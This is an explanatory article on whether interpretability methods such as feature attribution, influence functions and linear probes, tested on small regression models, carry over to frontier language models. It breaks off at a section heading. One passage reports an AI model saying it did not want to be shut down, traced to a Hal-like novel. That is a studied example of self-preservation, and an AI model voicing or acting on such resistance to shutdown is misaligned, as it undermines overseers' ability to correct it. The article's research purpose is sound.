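# Whether interpretability methods validated on small regression models transfer to frontier language models

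## Small regression models, language models and what transfer means

Interpretability research tries to explain which properties of its input a trained neural network represents, which of its parts carry out a given computation, and why it produces one output rather than another. Its main subject today is large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. But researchers first tested many of its methods on small regression models, which are much smaller networks trained to output a number or a vector, usually by minimising the squared error of their predictions. These models take little compute to train, and the experimenter often knows in advance what a correct explanation of them should look like, which nobody knows for a large language model.

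Opinion on studying small models is mixed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares well-studied small networks to the fruit flies and mice that many biology laboratories study in depth so that they can check each other's results. It also warns that relying on toy models may favor methods that fail in realistic settings.

### Three kinds of small regression model

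Ordinary regression is the oldest test bed. A researcher fits a linear model or a small network to a table of cases, each with a few input variables and one number to predict. With a single input variable, the least-squares line predicts ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄) at a new point u, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs. Raising u by one therefore changes the prediction by C/V. Any method for measuring how much an input or a training example matters has to agree with this formula.

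Later work trained transformers, the network design that language models use, on in-context linear regression. In this task, the model receives pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule and predicts the output for a new input. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the setup. Of the small regression models, these are the closest to language models because they share the same architecture.

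Other small networks reconstruct sparse inputs. Each takes a list of numbers, most of them zero, compresses it into a layer with fewer dimensions than the list has entries, and is trained to output the original list. The experimenter generated the entries and so knows every feature, meaning every property of the input that the network could represent and use. Researchers built these networks to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions.

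### The in-context regression task

For each training sequence, the experimenter draws a hidden vector t of D numbers from a standard normal distribution, then draws inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_K in the same way. Each output is

y_k = t·x_k + noise,

where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². The transformer reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and at every x_k it must predict y_k from what came before. The loss is the squared error of these predictions, averaged over the sequence. Because every sequence has a fresh t, the model cannot store the answer in its weights. It has to work out the rule from the examples in front of it, which is what "in-context learning" means.

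The best possible predictor follows from textbook statistics. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average value of y_k given everything seen so far, so the problem reduces to finding the average t given the examples. Stack the earlier inputs as rows of a matrix X and the earlier outputs in a vector y. The log-probability of the outputs under a candidate t falls with ‖y − Xt‖²/2σ², and the log-probability of t itself falls with ‖t‖²/2. Add the two penalties, multiply by 2σ², and the most probable t is the one that minimises ‖y − Xt‖² + σ²‖t‖². The expression is quadratic, so the distribution of t given the data is again normal and its peak is also its average. Setting the derivative to zero gives ridge regression:

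t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

In a one-dimensional example with noise variance 0.125 and data points (1, 2.1) and (2, 3.9), ridge regression estimates t as 9.9/5.125, or about 1.93, while ordinary least squares gives 9.9/5 = 1.98. The ridge estimate is slightly closer to zero because it incorporates the prior knowledge that t comes from a distribution centred there. Without noise, this shrinkage disappears and least squares is optimal.

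Garg and colleagues used the noiseless version in 20 dimensions with a transformer of 9.5 million parameters. With 20 examples, least squares recovers t exactly, while the transformer had a normalised error of 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006. Memorisation could not explain this accuracy, because training used 32 million hidden vectors, and picking the best of them for each test would have left an error of around 0.2.

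The optimum depends on the training distribution. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew the hidden vectors from a fixed list of M and varied M. For a finite list, the best answer is a weighted average of the M vectors rather than ridge regression, with more weight on vectors that fit the examples well. Up to about 64 vectors, the trained transformers followed this finite-list solution. Above that, they moved closer to ridge regression, even though this made them somewhat less accurate on their own training tasks. In that range, a researcher who assumed that the transformer had found the optimum for its training data would have been checking methods against the wrong answer.

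### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one. In the regression transformer of Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, each x and each y is a token, padded with zeros to a common length. The model first turns each token into a longer vector, and the length of that vector is the model's width. This vector begins the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

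h_new = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h′),

where h is the stream before the layer and h′ is the stream once attention has added its part. The stream at the end is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers wrote. That is why researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at the available positions, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of "value" vectors to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It maps the stream to a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream. All these intermediate values are called activations.

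After its last layer, a language model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A regression transformer outputs a single number instead.

### How much of the truth a small model gives away

Ground truth means the correct explanation of a model's computation, known independently of the method under test. Sharkey and colleagues note that the clearest case is a network whose weights researchers wrote by hand or compiled from a known program. A trained regression transformer provides less ground truth, because the ridge formula specifies what an ideal model outputs but not how the model computes it. Matrix inversion and many small corrective steps can produce the same number.

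Two studies show how wide that gap is, because they describe different mechanisms for closely related tasks. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) built by hand a transformer that computes the least-squares line directly for regression on one variable. It has two layers, two heads per layer and a width of four. Least squares requires dividing by the variance V, which this transformer does through layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations to a standard size. Transformers that Hagiwara then trained with a penalty on large weights mainly used the same method. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a single layer of standard attention on in-context regression with several variables. They found that it learned something close to one corrected step of gradient descent, which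 improves an estimate by moving it in the direction that reduces the error.

In Hagiwara's transformer, layer normalisation performs the division by rescaling different inputs by different amounts. An analysis that held the rescaling constant would lose the central step of the algorithm. Leaving layer normalisation out is a common shortcut, and a reasonable one for many purposes. Barez and colleagues, for example, omit it from their equations because it amounts to little more than a rescaling for any fixed input.

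Identifying a mechanism usually means fitting a model's intermediate outputs to candidate terms. In a follow-up with masked attention, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) fitted a trained transformer's intermediate outputs on 1,000 prompts to nine terms, including the pieces of the least-squares formula. The terms were chosen partly to bring the fit closer to perfect, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been fixed beforehand.

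Small models clearly give experimenters more control. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that observing activations supports claims of association, while altering them supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts. Without controlled supervision, it is largely impossible to check claims about what a model would have output on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody performed. The experimenter has that supervision in the regression task, because they can quickly change t, keep the inputs the same and recompute every output.

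### Four meanings of "transfer"

A method that gives the right answer on a regression transformer may transfer to language models in any of four senses: it can run on them, its output on them is correct, what it revealed about the small model is also true of them, or its output on them is useful. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Whether a method can run on a given model depends largely on the computing resources it needs. A lens, for example, translates activations from the middle of a language model into its vocabulary, which shows how the prediction of the next token develops from layer to layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier trained lenses had reached models of at most 20 billion parameters, in part because the translator's size grows with the square of the model's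 width. Each lens needs about 4,000 weights at width 64 and 67 million at width 8,192. The paper's version cuts the number of trainable parameters by up to 98.4%, so engineering is reducing this obstacle.

Correctness is harder to establish, because a method that has stopped working still produces output. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes an attempt to use two established techniques on language models, one that explains relations between words from attention patterns and one that infers properties of words from their embeddings. Both failed once the researchers systematically tested the assumptions behind them. In the strict sense, a method transfers if it still gives correct explanations on a different and larger kind of model.

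Transferring a finding is different from transferring a method. He and colleagues found that their small transformers perform something near gradient descent. Language models may do the same when a prompt contains examples, but their behaviour alone cannot show whether they do. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave twelve language models 50 numerical examples in a prompt and asked for the next output. On a task where one variable out of three mattered, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, against 0.12 for linear regression. So language models could do the task with no training specific to it, but many algorithms would produce those errors. A method can also transfer when the finding does not, as would happen if a sound method showed that a language model solves regression in some other way.

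Interpretability tools can be useful on large models even when they do not fully explain a behaviour. For example, adding or removing a direction in a chat model's residual stream can change whether the model refuses a request. Barez and colleagues point out that steering a model this way does not show that the direction captures all of how the model represents refusal. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a refusal direction and two other tools across 110 pairs of models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, using a map fitted by running unlabelled prompts through both models. How much of the tools' effect survived depended on the prompts used to fit the map. The result is encouraging for transfer among language models, but it offers little to someone starting from a regression transformer, which does not process text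 and so shares no prompts with a language model on which to fit such a map.

### How far apart the models are

The regression column below uses the transformer from Hoogland and colleagues, which has two layers and takes sequences of at most eight examples, each with an input of four numbers. A language model with seven billion parameters has about 135,000 times as many parameters as this transformer.

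| | Regression transformer | Language model with billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 51,717 | Billions |
| Width of the residual stream | 64 | Typically thousands |
| Number of features | A handful by design: the hidden vector, the inputs, the outputs, the position | Unknown; researchers have extracted millions |
| Output | One number per prediction | A logit for every token in a large vocabulary |
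| Training data | 128 million synthetic sequences from a known formula | Web-scale text with no known formula |
| Redundancy | Eight attention heads in all, so few possible substitutes | Other components can compensate when one is removed |
| Correct answer to check against | Yes for the ideal output; only in part for the mechanism | Rarely, except where researchers planted a behaviour or built the mechanism |

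Size is only one of these differences, and the others do not always change with it. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a language model with 3.4 million parameters and a width of 256. It reads real text and outputs logits, like the models in the right-hand column, but its size is much closer to those in the left. If a method validated on small regression models also works on this one, it transfers to a new kind of data and output, but it remains untested on a wide residual stream or millions of features.

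Redundancy is a particular concern because it can mislead researchers who test a component by removing it. If other components compensate, the output barely changes, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the component did nothing. Sharkey and colleagues list such backup behaviour among the things that current methods for tracing computations in language models handle badly.

The leading models of late 2026 have closed weights, so outsiders can send them prompts but cannot read or alter their activations. Nearly every method for explaining a mechanism requires one or the other. In 2024, Vacareanu and colleagues could use six of their twelve models only through prompts, and some developers did not disclose the number of parameters. Public tests therefore run mostly on smaller open models, like those in the study by Armstrong and colleagues. Evidence about the internals of frontier models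 comes mainly from the companies that build them. Sharkey and colleagues observe that these companies publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the result. A developer's report that a method works on its best model may well be right, but few people outside the company can repeat the experiment.

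## Feature attribution and influence functions

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its features, here meaning its input variables. A feature's score might be how much a flat's floor area added to its predicted price, or how much one word of a prompt raised the probability of the next word. Influence functions instead trace an output back to the training data. They estimate how removing or reweighting one training example would change the model. For linear regression, we can calculate both the feature scores and these changes exactly, so it is the easiest model for seeing what the methods compute and which assumptions they need.

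### Attribution in a linear model

Take the model f(x) = w·x + b. Integrated gradients, one of the most widely used attribution methods, compares the input x with a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − baseline_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i dα, with the gradient taken at baseline + α(x − baseline).

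In a linear model, the gradient with respect to x_i is w_i everywhere, so the attribution is w_i(x_i − baseline_i). The attributions sum to f(x) − f(baseline), the whole difference in output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. The value v(S) of a set of inputs S is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest vary at random. Add the inputs one at a time, note how much each addition changes v, and average over every possible order. If the inputs are independent,

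v(S) = b + Σ_{i in S} w_i x_i + Σ_{i not in S} w_i mean_i.

Adding input i replaces w_i mean_i with w_i x_i in the prediction, regardless of which inputs were added before it. Its Shapley value is therefore w_i(x_i − mean_i), which equals its integrated gradients attribution when the baseline is the average input.

Even in this simple case, the score depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a model adds £3,000 to a flat's price for each square metre of floor area. The area of a 100-square-metre flat contributes £300,000 compared with no floor area, and −£60,000 compared with an average flat of 120 square metres. Both numbers are right, and anyone who knows the baseline can recover the weight from either.

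Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Let x₁ and x₂ be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let the model be f(x) = x₁, so that x₂ has no effect. At the point x₁ = x₂ = 1, the Shapley values depend on what "vary at random" means:

- If the missing inputs come from their overall distribution, whatever the known inputs are, then x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.
- If they come from their distribution given the known inputs, then knowing x₂ = 1 raises the expected output to 0.8. Input x₂ contributes 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.4. Input x₁ gets the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6.

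The first choice credits only inputs that affect the output, but it can require running the model on combinations that never occur in the data. The second uses only realistic combinations, but it gives 40% of the credit to an input with a weight of zero. More data would not settle which choice is right, because they measure different things. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one group of correlated inputs is enough to make attribution to individual inputs fail, even for very simple functions, though attribution to whole groups can still work. Words in a sentence depend heavily on each other, so a language model's inputs are never close to independent.

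### From linear models to networks

One way to explain a network is to fit a linear model to its outputs and interpret that model instead. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, tried this on small regression networks. On a dataset of medical costs, the linear model reproduced the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.78, while the network reached 0.87. Ordinary linear regression also scored 0.78, so the linear model kept none of the network's advantage in accuracy.

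Researchers more often apply attribution to the network itself, and for images they display the scores as a map over the pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that barely changes cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random.

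Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the method does depend on the weights. But when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of random layers. The linear formula helps to explain why. Each score multiplies a weight by the distance between the input and its baseline, so a black pixel compared with a black baseline scores zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the object survives. (The paper gives half the correct value for integrated gradients on a linear model, through a slip in the integral, but the experiments do not depend on it.)

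Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data as well as the method. Guided backpropagation passed on purpose-built tasks with several objects per image, where the relevant object was known. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that integrated gradients scores lose their rank correlation once the last layer is random, but found that results also vary with how the random weights are drawn. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the model, not that they are correct.

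### The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved

A user of attribution scores often wants to know what would happen if an input changed. For instance, would a higher income improve a loan applicant's chances? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two properties which make integrated gradients and Shapley values attractive also make them unreliable for this purpose. The first is completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. The other is linearity, which applies when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input. Each input must then get the score that its own function would get alone. (Shapley values lose this property if the missing inputs depend on the known ones, as the 0.4 for x₂ shows.)

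A positive attribution does not always mean that raising an input will raise the output. Suppose f(u) = 3u − u², the baseline is 0, and the output to be explained is at u = 2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(2) − f(0) = 2. But the slope at u = 2 is −1, so raising u would lower the output. The attribution measures the total change in output from the baseline to u = 2, not the effect of raising u further.

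The general proof uses this gap. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a flexible enough model class contains a model that has both, because changing the function far from the input changes the score without affecting the behaviour nearby. A test based only on such scores therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case, its true-positive and true-negative rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof doesn't apply to linear models, because a linear function can't change far from the input while staying the same near it. But even for very simple nonlinear functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a randomly drawn a, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline.

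Worst cases might be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict which direction an output would move and whether it would move much. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

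A gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. For larger changes, one can alter the input and run the model again. This takes many runs, but it measures the effect the user wants to know about.

### Token attribution in language models

Choosing a baseline is harder for text, because no token means "nothing". *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used the embedding of the end-of-sequence token and called it a neutral default. This is a reasonable convention, but the model has learned that this token marks the end of a text, and a different baseline would produce different scores.

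The difficulty remains with methods that avoid gradients, such as occlusion, which masks or replaces a token and measures the change in output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two requirements: attributions should predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions should give the model the kind of inputs it saw in training. Gradients fail the first because they describe tiny changes to the input, and swapping a whole token is a much bigger change. If the model never saw masked text in training, occlusion fails the second.

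Recent comparisons of token attribution on language models are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Noiser* (2025) scored ten methods on six models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. On the LongRA benchmark, where higher is better, occlusion averaged 3.01, integrated gradients 2.25 and SHAP 1.95. But the two Gemma models have identical scores for most methods, which looks like an error. Without them, occlusion barely leads integrated gradients, 2.79 to 2.73, and SHAP remains behind at 1.87. The paper's own method, which adds bounded noise to the token embeddings, scored highest with or without the Gemma models.

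The metrics used to score attribution methods are also in doubt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tested attribution on six models, warns that results depend on whether the experimenter masks deleted tokens or replaces them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that two common metrics compare methods unfairly when the methods' attribution scores have different averages, because the metrics then keep different amounts of the prompt. Its corrected versions hold that amount fixed. None of these tests has a ground truth like w_i(x_i − baseline_i). They check whether removing high-scoring tokens changes the output more than removing others, which is close to what occlusion already measures.

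When a language model writes a long answer, part of the prompt's effect on the final answer runs through the tokens generated earlier, a complication that a regression model with one output does not have. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) linked the attributions of successive tokens into a graph to capture these indirect effects. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graph beat direct attribution in all 40 tests on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. This is good evidence that direct attribution misses part of the prompt's effect, though the tests again scored attributions by perturbing the prompt.

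Attention weights are a popular alternative, but they do worse. *LLMs Explain't* found that by the middle layers, the vector at a token's position no longer closely matched that token's original embedding. The attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the token embeddings or added noise to the attention scores.

Token attribution can still show which parts of a prompt affect the output when a specified substitute replaces them. Occlusion needs only the model's output probabilities, so outsiders can use it on closed models whose developers reveal those probabilities.

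### Deleting one point from a regression

Influence functions have a cleaner starting point, because least squares has an exact formula for deleting a data point. The fitted weights θ̂ satisfy XᵀXθ̂ = Xᵀy. Without point i, the new weights θ′ satisfy

(XᵀX − x_i x_iᵀ)θ′ = Xᵀy − x_i y_i.

Moving the term with x_i x_iᵀ to the right gives XᵀXθ′ = Xᵀy − x_i e′_i, where e′_i = y_i − x_i·θ′ is the new model's error on the deleted point. Hence θ′ = θ̂ − (XᵀX)⁻¹x_i e′_i. To find e′_i, multiply by x_iᵀ and write h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i. The result is e′_i = e_i/(1 − h_i), where e_i is the original model's error on the same point. So the exact change is

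θ′ − θ̂ = −(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i e_i / (1 − h_i).

The quantity h_i is the point's leverage. It measures how far the fitted value at point i would rise if y_i rose by one.

An influence function avoids refitting by reducing the point's weight very slightly and extrapolating in a straight line to full removal. If the point loses a fraction s of its weight, the same algebra gives a change of −(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i s e_i/(1 − s h_i). For tiny s the denominator is close to 1. Extending that straight line to s = 1 gives the first-order estimate,

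θ′ − θ̂ ≈ −(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i e_i,

which is the exact answer without the division by 1 − h_i.

The least-squares line through the origin for the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4) has a slope of 17/14, or about 1.214. Without the third point, the slope is exactly 1.

| Deleted point | Leverage | Exact change in slope | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.016 | +0.015 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.086 | +0.061 |
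| (3, 4) | 9/14 | −0.214 | −0.077 |

The estimate is nearly right for the first point but captures barely a third of the last point's effect. It still puts the three points in the right order. Leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters, so when there are many data points per parameter, most leverages are small and the two columns nearly match. When there are more parameters than data points, XᵀX has no inverse and neither formula applies.

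### What influence functions estimate in a network

For a general model trained on n examples, the estimated effect of deleting example z is

θ′ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the curvature matrix, which holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, that it has a single minimum, and that training reached it. Neural networks generally violate all three assumptions.

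Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the actual effects of deleting training examples and training further. For a tiny network that classified irises, estimates computed with the exact curvature matrix had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual effects. This network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more nearly convex, and the correlation was only 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The comparison covered only the 40 training examples with the highest estimated influence, which favoured the estimates.

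On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. That result is harder to interpret because the retraining was noisy. Two more rounds of training on all the data changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, so the effect of deleting a single image would be hard to detect. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and also questioned the procedures used to validate the method.

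In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explained much of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining by separating it into five sources. Three are differences in what is being calculated: retraining starts from scratch while the estimate starts from the trained weights, a damping term added to make the Hessian invertible keeps the weights close to their trained values, and the network had not finished training. The other two are calculation errors, from extrapolating linearly and from solving the equations approximately. In most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the first three differences.

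Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response. For squared error, it is the set of weights that minimises

(1/n) Σ_j ½(new prediction_j − current prediction_j)² − (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_current‖².

The new target raises the loss on example z while changing the weights and the predictions on the training data as little as possible. On handwritten digits, influence estimates for five networks had correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch. Their correlations with the new target were between 0.81 and 0.99, although the rank correlation was only 0.52 for one network.

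This problem could not have appeared in linear regression, because at the least-squares solution with λ = 0, the expression above differs from the leave-one-out loss only by a constant, so the two targets coincide. The estimate of 0.077 in the table is wrong because of straight-line extrapolation, which turned out to be a minor source of error in networks. A researcher who validated influence functions only on regression would have worried about leverage instead.

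### Influence functions on language models

A curvature matrix with billions of rows is too large to invert directly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. This let them estimate influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters, considering only the weights in the MLP layers.

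"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compared EK-FAC influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response, first on small networks trained on standard regression and image datasets, then on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five test prompts. In every case, EK-FAC matched an older, far slower solver and beat a method that ignores curvature. Retraining models to check the estimates would have taken too much compute, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was not compared with the proximal Bregman response. Its results therefore rely on an approximation last tested on a model about 64 times smaller.

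When an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down, the most influential training text for the 810-million-parameter model merely shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, it was a passage from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal faces being left behind. Influence was also spread widely. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the sequences searched accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the prompt. Unexpectedly, influence fell almost to zero when a training text contained the right phrases in reverse order, with those from the answer before those from the prompt.

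In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) returned to retraining, using models small enough to make it feasible. They trained one model on a full dataset and a second on the same data after removing every sentence they could find with a given property, such as a grammatical construction. For the test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

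How well this worked depended on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", only 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%, though keyword search did worse. These figures rely on comparing the right answer with a wrong one, and for reflexives, using the right answer alone was not enough. As in the tests by Grosse and colleagues, the method that ignored curvature was consistently the weakest.

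The poor result for facts is partly a problem with the ground truth. Removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, cut accuracy on well-supported facts by less than four percentage points. Of the top ten sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned just one of the two names. Some of these may be real influences, since a model can predict "Paris" partly because Paris is common. Others look like artefacts, because scaling every gradient to the same length gives extra weight to fragments like a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a test of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

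Influence functions have worked better for finding groups of useful examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used them to find sentences that help a language model with 67 million parameters learn a grammatical rule without directly illustrating it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed and found that removing the most influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Scores for single sentences can still miss redundancy. If a hundred sentences teach the same rule, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the model needs the group.

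## Linear probes

Unlike feature attribution and influence functions, linear probes are used to study a network's activations. A researcher fits a linear model, the probe, to predict some quantity from the activations, such as the size of a number in the prompt or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that quantity that a weighted sum can recover.

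### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher runs p inputs through the network and records one activation vector from each, usually from the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. These vectors form the rows of a matrix H with n columns, one per dimension, and the quantity to predict goes into a vector z. When the quantity is a number, ridge regression gives the probe's weights:

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀz.

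This is the formula from the in-context task, with activations as the inputs and a penalty λ that the researcher chooses. For a yes-or-no label, researchers usually use logistic regression, which converts w·h + b into a probability and finds the w and b that make the true labels most likely.

The researcher then scores the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it. The score is usually accuracy for labels and R² for numbers. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average has an R² below 0. Fitting a separate probe at each layer shows where in the network a quantity becomes readable.

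### Probes on regression transformers

In-context regression suits probing because the experimenter can compute any intermediate quantity that a solver might need. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) probed transformers for two such quantities, the moment vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The probes recovered both from the later layers, and the moment vector became readable earlier than the weights, as expected if the model computes the weights from the moment vector. The probes did worse on a control transformer that was trained on a single fixed rule and so had nothing to infer from its examples.

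However, a small neural network recovered both quantities better than a linear probe, so even these transformers did not store them in the form a linear probe assumes. The result is also consistent with more than one algorithm, because gradient descent starting from zero takes its first step in the direction Xᵀy and so would produce the moment vector too.

Regression on one variable allows a closer match because the closed-form solution, ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄), has few terms. Hagiwara trained a small transformer ten times to output this prediction and examined one of the trained models in detail. A single value in its last layer had by far the largest output weight. Across 1,000 new prompts, that value had a correlation of 0.995 with a weighted sum of ȳ, (C/V)(u − x̄) and two terms that the formula does not need. The weights on those two extra terms were close to zero.

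This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it looks, because training pushed the output towards the least-squares prediction and this one value made up most of the output. It would have matched the formula however the model computed it. The division by V is a better test. In the transformer that Hagiwara built by hand, layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation proportional to V, so in a trained model that uses the same method, the reciprocals of the two should correlate strongly across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs, and it was 0.51 in the run with the lowest prediction error. In the follow-up with masked attention, it again exceeded 0.9 in only two of ten runs. Training therefore produces the hand-built method only some of the time, and a probing result from one trained model may not hold for the next.

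### Why the check is weaker on a wide model

Hagiwara fitted at most ten coefficients to 1,000 prompts, so chance could not have produced a near-perfect match. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe fitted to them could easily match by chance. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows when this can happen.

Take p points in n dimensions and give each point one of two labels. The points must be in general position, which means that any n of them are linearly independent. Let C(p, n) be the number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces Cover's argument, which adds one point at a time. If a plane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, then tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, and the labelling extends in two ways. If no such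 plane exists, it extends in only one. Forcing the plane through the new point uses up one dimension, so C(p, n − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Hence

C(p + 1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n − 1).

A single point has two labellings, and repeating the step from there gives

C(p, n) = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

The chance that a linear probe can perfectly fit random labels on p examples is the number of labellings it can fit divided by 2^p, the total number of labellings. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) points out that this is a cumulative binomial probability, equal to the chance of getting fewer than n heads in p − 1 fair coin tosses, where n is the number of dimensions. For 1,000 labelled examples, the chance rises abruptly around 500 dimensions.

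| Dimensions | Chance of fitting 1,000 random labels perfectly |
|---|---|
| 64 | About 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |
| 450 | 0.08% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 550 | 99.92% |
| 8,192 | 100% |

A perfect fit to 1,000 labels is overwhelming evidence that the activations of the 64-dimensional regression transformer contain something related to the labels, but the same fit is no evidence of this for a language model of width 8,192. Probes that predict numbers behave similarly. Least squares fitted to 1,000 random targets explains about 6% of the variance on average with 64 dimensions and all of it with 8,192.

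Real activations may not be in general position. If two prompts produce identical activations but have different labels, no probe can separate them at any width. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable whenever points are not in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) adds that the exact number is then harder to find. The table therefore gives the worst case for a wide model, and researchers rarely know how far a particular set of activations falls short of it.

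### Held-out data, control labels and regularisation

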